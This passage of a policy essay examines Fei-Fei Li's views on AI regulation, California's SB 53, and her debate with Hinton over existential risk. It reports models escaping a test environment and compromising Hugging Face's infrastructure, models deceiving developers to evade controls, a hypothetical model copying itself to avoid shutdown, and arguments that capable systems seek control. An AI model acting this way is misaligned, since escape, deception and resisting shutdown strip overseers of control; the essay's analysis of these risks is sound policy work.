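Li led the resulting working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June. The report endorsed no bill, and its authors did not speak for their institutions. Wiener drew on the report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes SB 53 as an effort to carry out the report's recommendations and as "much narrower than its predecessor".

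**Disclosure.** The report found that the public knows too little about how companies build and test their models, and cited HAI's Transparency Index as part of the evidence. It recommended more disclosure about training data, safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects afterward. SB 53 mainly adopted the recommendations about safety. It defines a large frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize its risk assessments when it releases a new model. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. It doesn't set a standard for the plan, so a company can comply with a weak plan if it describes the plan honestly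 and follows it.

A company can create a serious danger without breaking any law, and ordinary whistleblower rules may not protect an employee who reports it. The report therefore suggested protecting people who report such risks in good faith, and raised the question of whether to include contractors. SB 53 protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has complied with the law, but only if their work involves assessing or handling critical safety incidents. Lawmakers took contractors out of the bill, although SB 1047 would have protected them.

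Outside researchers who test a model for flaws may violate the company's terms of use, and the company can then suspend their accounts or sue them. The report recommended a safe harbor, a legal protection for people who test models in good faith, like those some computer security researchers have. SB 53 did not include one. It requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but lets them choose the assessors. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

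**Harmful events.** Aviation and medicine have systems for collecting accident reports so that regulators can spot patterns. The report proposed a similar system for AI, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. Under SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services collects the reports. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can also report incidents.

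SB 53 defines an incident narrowly, because late amendments limited several categories to events that hurt someone. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but not during a test designed to elicit that behavior. An escape that damages only computers could therefore go unreported in California. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told European regulators about it, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, which also mentions assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events.

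The 2025 report compared regulatory thresholds based on the developer's size, the cost or compute of training, the model's measured abilities, and its reach among users. It described compute as the most practical measure of training cost but advised combining it with other measures. It cautioned against relying on the developer's size, since a small company can build a powerful model, and recommended that the state be able to adjust the thresholds. SB 53 combines compute with revenue, a measure of the developer's size. A developer that exceeds only the compute threshold must report incidents but has to publish only a short description of each model. The Department of Technology will recommend changes to the thresholds each year, but the legislature has to enact them, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency update the compute threshold itself.

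SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its liability for catastrophic harm. It caps civil penalties at $1 million, compared with up to $15 million for a first violation under SB 1047 in the $150 million example. SB 53 therefore addresses most of Li's objections to SB 1047, except perhaps the one about universities. Stanford takes in billions of dollars a year, so it might count as a large frontier developer if it ever trained a model above the compute threshold.

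Crediting the law to Li would still be wrong. Wiener wrote both bills. Encode Justice and two other advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, Anthropic supported it, and lawmakers weakened it to answer its opponents. The final version of SB 1047 already included whistleblower protection, incident reports and published safety plans before the working group existed.

CalCompute also came from SB 1047, and even Lofgren had supported that part of the bill. SB 53 sets up a 14-member consortium to plan the cluster, which would preferably be within the University of California. The plan is due by January 1, 2027. The consortium can start only after the legislature appropriates money for it, and building the cluster would require much more money.

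## "Science, not science fiction": evidence, existential risk and independent testing

In February 2025, after the veto of SB 1047 and before the California report came out, Li set out three principles for AI policy in a *Financial Times* article. She returned to them a few days later in her keynote at the AI Action Summit in Paris, where political leaders, officials and AI researchers met on February 10 and 11.

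Li's best-known principle is that policy should rest on science, not science fiction. According to Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says AI policy must be based on ‘science’* (2025), Li wanted policymakers to deal with AI as it is now and ignore visions of "utopia or apocalypse". She argued that chatbots "are not forms of intelligence with intentions, free will or consciousness", and that officials who understood this could avoid "the distraction of far-fetched scenarios".

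She also asked governments to put pragmatism ahead of ideology. She explained in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) that this meant creating guardrails while protecting innovation. Finally, she wanted policy to support the whole AI ecosystem, including universities and open-source developers. Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li warns policymakers not to let sci-fi sensationalism shape AI rules* quotes her warning that the field would lose curiosity-driven research and open-source work if a handful of companies held all the resources. HAI uses the same argument to support public computing.

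Few people would argue against pragmatism, and support for universities is popular in both parties. The principle about science is more contested because it depends on who decides which dangers are fiction.

### What Li told Geoffrey Hinton

On October 4, 2023, Li had given a fuller account of her views on existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of control) when she appeared in Toronto with Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton's students had used her ImageNet database in 2012 to show how well neural networks could recognize objects. By the time of the Toronto event, he had spent about six months warning the public that AI might wipe out humanity.

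In Coconote's transcript, *Insights from Radical AI Founders Event*, Hinton expected machines to become much smarter than people because they can share what they learn far more efficiently. Thousands of copies of one model can each study different data and then pool what they have learned by exchanging about a trillion numbers, while people teach each other in sentences that carry a few hundred bits. He then argued that any system pursuing a goal will set itself smaller goals, just as someone who wants to go to Europe must first get to the airport. Because more control helps with almost any goal, he expected such a system to seek it, and he thought people would be unable to stop something far more intelligent than they are. He stressed that all this was very uncertain. He also saw some hope: because these systems did not evolve to compete, their makers might be able to build ones that never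 seek control.

Li divided his worries into two groups. She put extinction in the first and called it an interesting subject for universities and think tanks. In the second she put the dangers she considered "much more real": weapons, disinformation, lost jobs and discrimination. She added the growing gap in computing power between companies and universities to this second group, which she called "catastrophic", using the word more broadly than SB 53 does.

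She gave two reasons for the division. Because people listened to her, she felt a responsibility to avoid hyperbole, especially with policymakers. She also thought that a machine takeover would have to pass through a "messy process" full of people. She pointed out that a nuclear weapon takes more than a theory of fission. Someone has to obtain uranium or plutonium, do the engineering and find the talent, and others have a chance to intervene at each stage.

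The comparison is helpful, but it has a weakness that Li partly conceded when she called nuclear technology much narrower. Uranium is scarce and hard to move, while a trained model is a file, and once someone has copied it, the chances to step in largely disappear. The chips needed to train the largest models are more like uranium because they are expensive and come from few suppliers.

Hinton and Li disagreed less than their reputations suggest. Hinton said he had also believed for years that existential risk was a subject for philosophers, because he thought the danger was far off. Later in the conversation, he agreed with Li that the other risks were more urgent. Li told him she did not dispute that extinction was something "we need to be thinking about". In the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li draw thousands to talk about responsible AI*, she describes her outlook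 as "a sense of urgency of responsibility" and rejects the label of delusional optimism.

### Impossible, unlikely or unhelpful

A person who dismisses talk of extinction might mean that AI can't cause it, that it probably won't, or that the possibility is a poor basis for policy. Li has not claimed that AI can't cause extinction, and what she told Hinton implies that it could.

Li has suggested that AI is unlikely to end humanity, without giving a probability. In May 2025 she told the PBS interview program *Firing Line* that the extremes of ending humanity and bringing only utopia "hardly exist for any technology". She noted that fire could kill but also changed how people ate and lived. Earlier inventions provide some evidence, but none of them could write software or carry out a plan, so they are weaker evidence about AI than about a new kind of engine.

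Li's clearest and most frequent claim is that the possibility of existential risk is a poor guide to policy. On the same program she called deriving policy from hyperbole "not very constructive to our society". Stanford HAI's *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li* introduces another interview by explaining that existential worries are not her priority and that she is more concerned about risks "here and now".

This last claim doesn't follow from the low probability. If the chance of an irreversible disaster were one in a thousand each year, it would be about 3% over 30 years. Engineers build large dams to withstand floods with an even lower annual chance. Li needs to show that thinking about the disaster leads to worse laws, which it sometimes does. A legislator can't tell from "AI may end humanity" what to require of anyone, and a law written in a panic could badly damage research without making anybody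 safer. But engineers can check a claim like "a model may break out of the computer it is being tested on", and a law can require them to.

Li also thinks that remote scenarios take attention away from present harms. There was little sign of this in politics until recently. Kahn (2026) reports in *Push for AI regulation mounts as talk of AI's "existential" risks go mainstream* that before September 2026, politicians who discussed AI rules at all talked mostly about data centers, utility bills, jobs, education, mental health, discrimination and civil liberties. SB 1047 was an exception. Li's worry could still prove correct, since attention is limited and extinction is now front-page news. But some measures, such as outside testing and incident reports, help with both kinds of danger.

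### Does a dangerous machine need intentions?

Li argues against the extreme scenarios partly on the grounds that AI is a tool. "Tools don't have independent values—their values are human values," she said in *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, a spring 2024 interview in Issues in Science and Technology. She added that when she felt low about the future, it was because people act irresponsibly, distort what AI is, and use it to gain money and power, not because of the technology itself.

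She elaborated in a podcast from the Berggruen Institute, a research organization, published in Chinese in 凤凰网's *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026). Li, who wrote her doctorate partly under the consciousness researcher Christof Koch, described consciousness as a continuum from awareness to free will and agency. She had seen no clear evidence that a machine-learning model has the awareness people have. Models learn patterns from data and predict new ones, and she saw nothing in their behavior that this mathematics could not explain. They also lack a body, which she considered closely tied to awareness.

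Li may well be right about all of this, but that doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. Hinton's argument requires only a system that can choose steps toward a goal, which a chess program does without wanting or feeling anything. Mathematics can explain a harmful action as fully as a harmless one. HAI's own glossary, printed beside Li's post-summit interview, includes "loss of human control (systems pursuing goals in unsafe ways)" in AI safety without mentioning consciousness.

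The word "intentions" causes some of the confusion, because in everyday use it covers both a conscious wish and a plan that guides behavior. Li has good grounds for doubting that chatbots have conscious wishes, but it is harder to deny that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, follow plans. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the damage did not depend on whether they had consciously wished to do it.

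Her claim that AI's values are human values has a similar gap. People choose the training data and the goals, so they are responsible for the results. But they can still get results they didn't choose if the goal they wrote down differs from the one they had in mind. A developer can therefore lose control of a system and still be responsible for it.

None of this proves Hinton right. He quickly concluded that because control is useful, every capable system will seek it, although he hoped developers could build systems that don't. Experiments are needed to find out whether they can, and since Li insists on science, she ought to want those experiments done.

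### What counts as evidence

A government that accepted only past harm as evidence would act too late on any danger that is sudden or irreversible. Li's own examples include regulation both after and before harm occurs. On *Firing Line* she recalled that early cars caused more fatal accidents than cars do now, and that the country responded with seat belts and speed limits instead of shutting down Ford. Learning from accidents works when each one is small enough to survive and study. She also cited the Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies test a drug before they may sell it, so a regulator who followed that example would act before anyone was harmed.

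The report Li co-led for California, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, takes a broader view of evidence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) include "not only observed harms but also prediction and analysis", so long as these draw on technical methods and historical experience. They list comparisons with past cases, modeling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. Medicine can prioritize randomized trials because its science is mature, but AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, they argue, so policymakers have to combine several weaker kinds of evidence.

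They also warn that without safeguards powerful AI could cause severe and in some cases "potentially irreversible harms", though they acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely these harms are. They argue that California should prepare anyway, because early choices about a technology are hard to reverse, as the history of the internet shows. The draft's reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, who had defended SB 1047 against Li the year before.

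Under this rule, a scenario's strangeness is no reason to reject it. Suppose testers put a model in a simulated company, tell it that it will be shut down, and find that it copies itself to another machine in 30 of 100 trials. The result would count as evidence even though the company doesn't exist and nobody was harmed. Officials could ask how realistic the simulation was, whether other teams found the same rate, and which safeguards lowered it. Without test results to support it, a prediction that superintelligent machines will kill everyone by a certain date would count for much less.

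The rule is compatible with Li's slogan if "science fiction" means speculation that nobody has tried to test, but conflicts with it if the phrase covers every danger that has not yet occurred. Her *Financial Times* article, which calls for concentrating on present-day AI, can be read the second way. It appeared only four months before the report that carries her name.

It is hard to decide how much evidence a government should need before it regulates. If the standard is too low, any frightening story can justify a law that burdens small developers. But a standard that is too high leaves the least studied risks unregulated because they are little studied, and gives companies, which hold much of the relevant data, less reason to share it. Bommasani and Singer's team addressed part of this problem by recommending policies that generate evidence, such as disclosure and incident reporting, which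 a government can require before it knows how large the danger is. If the danger turns out to be small, these policies will have done much less harm than a ban, though they offer little protection if a disaster happens before anyone has read the reports.

### Rob Reich's dissent

Rob Reich, a political scientist at HAI, drew a different lesson from the Paris summit. In an interview that appeared on the same page as Li's, he agreed that AI consciousness and free will "remain science fiction rather than science", but he called it "a dangerous myopia" to dismiss safety concerns for the sake of faster development. He did not name Li and mainly criticized the summit, where US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement, which Reich considered already watered down.

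Reich accepts Li's premise about consciousness but rejects the conclusion that many people draw from it. Li wants guardrails that protect innovation and Reich wants both innovation and safety, but they differ over which mistake is more likely. Li worries that exaggerated fear will produce bad laws, while Reich worried that governments had stopped paying attention even as AI companies' own leaders were predicting radically transformative AI. Given what happened at the Paris summit, Reich understood that moment better, because the governments there were in little danger of overreacting to talk of an apocalypse.

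Reich's argument about the motives of big AI companies is weaker. Some critics suspect that these companies promote safety rules to shut out smaller rivals. Reich replied that this suspicion "collapses" after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had nearly matched the leading models at a fraction of the cost. But a cheap new competitor might give established companies more reason to seek protection. The computer scientist Andrew Ng makes the critics' accusation in R&D World, claiming that leading laboratories spread fear to get laws against open-weight models. Li, quoted in the same article, accepts that AI creates cybersecurity risks but is more concerned about extreme rhetoric, and calls the choice between open and closed models artificial.

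The view of Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at HAI, was closer to Li's. She welcomed the safety research presented at the summit's side events because it dealt with present-day harms and had moved "beyond hypothetical risks". HAI published all three views together on its website, which reflects how far it is from having a single position.

### Li's position in late 2026

By the summer of 2026 Li was criticizing her own industry more openly. In an interview with Bloomberg's *The Circuit*, summarized in Chinese in 小小's *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕* (2026), she objected to Silicon Valley's stories about human extinction and all-powerful machines, which she thought were distracting people from real policy work. She named no company, but argued that anyone who claims to know better than everybody else what is good for humanity is dangerous. She didn't blame the public's fear on ignorance, because people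 who expect AI to take their jobs stand to lose dignity and control over their lives. She sometimes blamed herself for having explained the technology badly.

Within weeks, extinction became a mainstream subject. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of whom resigned, accused the leading companies of recklessness. Kahn reports that their warnings dominated the news for a week. He attributes the impact partly to the Hugging Face incident and similar episodes, and partly to people's own experience with AI agents. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly supported a coordinated slowdown.

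On September 22 Li gave another interview, to Bloomberg Television. 凤凰网's *李飞飞谈AI安全* (2026) reports that she called for more oversight by independent bodies and the public sector. She said a company's researchers can assess their own model, but that can't replace broader standards that government, industry and universities develop together. In her view, existential risk ultimately depends on how people choose to build, govern and use AI, and people must stay in control. Earlier the same day President Trump had told the United Nations General Assembly that the existential threat was a hoax. Li did not go nearly that far, since her view implies that bad choices could bring the risk about.

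She called for independent testing before the crisis. In 2023 she told the Toronto audience that benchmarks should cover issues that matter to society as well as raw ability, and mentioned work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. In the 2024 interview she compared AI with ibuprofen, which most people trust, though they can't explain how it works, because both public and private researchers have studied it. She wanted the public sector to study AI in the same way, and regretted that HAI had too little money to compare language models as well as it wished.

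The comparison also shows that her proposal still needs a way to stop a release. A drug that fails its trials can't be sold, but a model that scores poorly on a benchmark can be, unless a law forbids it. The September report of her remarks doesn't specify who could stop a release or what result would justify it. Amodei's offer at the time was more concrete in one way, since he promised to put independent evaluators permanently in Anthropic's offices and named the nonprofit METR as his preferred partner. But a company that picks its own evaluator can also replace it, a problem that Li's shared public standards would fix.

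OpenAI also paused the training of its most capable models that September after a containment failure. The failure was far from a catastrophe and provides little evidence about the odds of extinction. But it shows that engineers now have to prevent models from getting past the limits their developers set, and legislators who want rules on containment can cite actual failures without taking a view on machine consciousness. The larger part of Hinton's scenario, in which such a system outwits everyone and keeps control, is still a forecast.

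Some of what once seemed like science fiction has become real, and sooner than Li expected. She recalled in the Berggruen podcast that she had thought algorithms that could understand what was happening in a picture were still many years away. HAI's announcement of the third report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, describes AI as a technology that "has outrun both expectations and governance". A law can take two years to pass and then stay in force for ten, so legislators who consider only what AI can do today will end up regulating obsolete systems.

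Li's emphasis has changed more than her position. In 2023 she thought extinction deserved study, put other dangers first and wanted public benchmarks, and she held all three views in 2026. In early 2025 she stressed that far-fetched scenarios were a distraction. By September 2026, when the companies were asking to slow down, she was stressing human control and outside checks on increasingly capable systems. But she had attacked the industry's extinction talk only a month earlier, so this was not a major change of view. It would be a real change if she named a test result that should stop a developer from releasing a model, even if nobody had yet been hurt.
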